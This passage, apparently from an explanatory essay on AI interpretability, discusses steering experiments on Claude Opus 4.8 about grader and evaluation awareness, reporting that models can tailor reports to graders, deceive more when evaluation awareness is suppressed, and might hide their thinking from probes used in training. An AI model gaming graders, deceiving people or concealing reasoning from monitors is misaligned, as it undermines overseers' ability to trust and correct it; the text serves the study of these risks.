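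This is stronger evidence than the 5% figure for Claude Opus 4.8, because changing the representation changed what the model did. At least some of the model's habits depended on representing a grader, and those habits earned reward, but they mostly concerned presentation. The researchers saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when they suppressed grader awareness, and they didn't test whether strengthening it would make the model exploit its graders more.

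The experiment also doesn't show that the model wanted reward. A model could learn to associate signs of grading with a certain style of report, just as people write more formally when they know someone will file the document. Steering would weaken that association too. Højmark and colleagues' contrastive test helps because it changes what the grader rewards, whereas this experiment weakened the model's idea that there was a grader.

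Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's own staff used the model for coding. That might partly explain why a model behaves differently in training and in use, but it can't fully explain it, because when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward declined while grader awareness fell only slightly.

Another steering experiment, *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, tested the choice between a good answer and a good score more directly. It gave a model tasks with grading instructions under which a better answer could earn a lower score. Steering away from the idea of automated grading made the model more likely to give the better answer. It also made the model much more likely to play fairly in a separate game, but under strong steering the model often reinterpreted what the game was about, so it is unclear what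 its fair play meant. Steering towards automated grading made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more.

### How far to trust evidence from inside

Steering a model can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept being steered. Anthropic tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 by suppressing its awareness of being evaluated and, for comparison, suppressing directions unrelated to evaluation, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing evaluation awareness made the model behave worse, for example by deceiving people more often. Suppressing the unrelated directions had a similar but smaller effect, and one of them reduced the model's remarks about being evaluated about as much as the evaluation-awareness directions did. The steering also lowered the quality of the model's output, so some of the change in behaviour may have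 come from disrupting the model. A tester who tried only the evaluation-awareness directions would have missed this.

Different ways of reading a model can also give conflicting results. For the later model, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness using probes, translated activations, and the model's own estimate, given afterwards, of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognised. The methods might measure different kinds of awareness, or some might be inaccurate.

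In the same card, the model refused to continue a harmful text that someone had started for it. The translated activations repeatedly suggested that it suspected a test, though it never said so. Anthropic could not tell from this example whether the suspicion had contributed to the refusal. Answering that would require suppressing the suspicion and seeing whether the model still refused.

Steering could in principle allow a test that nobody can run from outside the system. Suppose an experimenter can find where a cook represents the diner's wish and where it represents the form's reading. When the form reads "beans", the experimenter changes the cook's representation of the wish to "fish" and leaves its representation of the reading alone. A preference-directed cook makes fish, while a measurement-directed cook still makes beans. The experimenter doesn't have to announce anything, so the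 cook has less reason to suspect a test. But the two representations have to be separate, and finding them requires examples in which the wish and the reading differ and someone knows the wish. For preferences that nobody can check, the experimenter would have to hope that a representation found in easier cases means the same thing in harder ones.

The diamond detector had the same problem. A probe trained on cases that people can judge might learn to detect either what is true or what people would judge to be true. Looking inside the model helps get around Friedl and colleagues' theorem only if something other than those cases favours learning what is true.

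Using a probe to train the model creates a further problem, because the probe's output becomes another measurement. The model could earn a better score by no longer thinking about the grader, or by thinking about it in a form that the probe can't detect. Anthropic's researchers sometimes fixed problems in training that their probes had revealed, but never used the probes' scores directly as a training signal.
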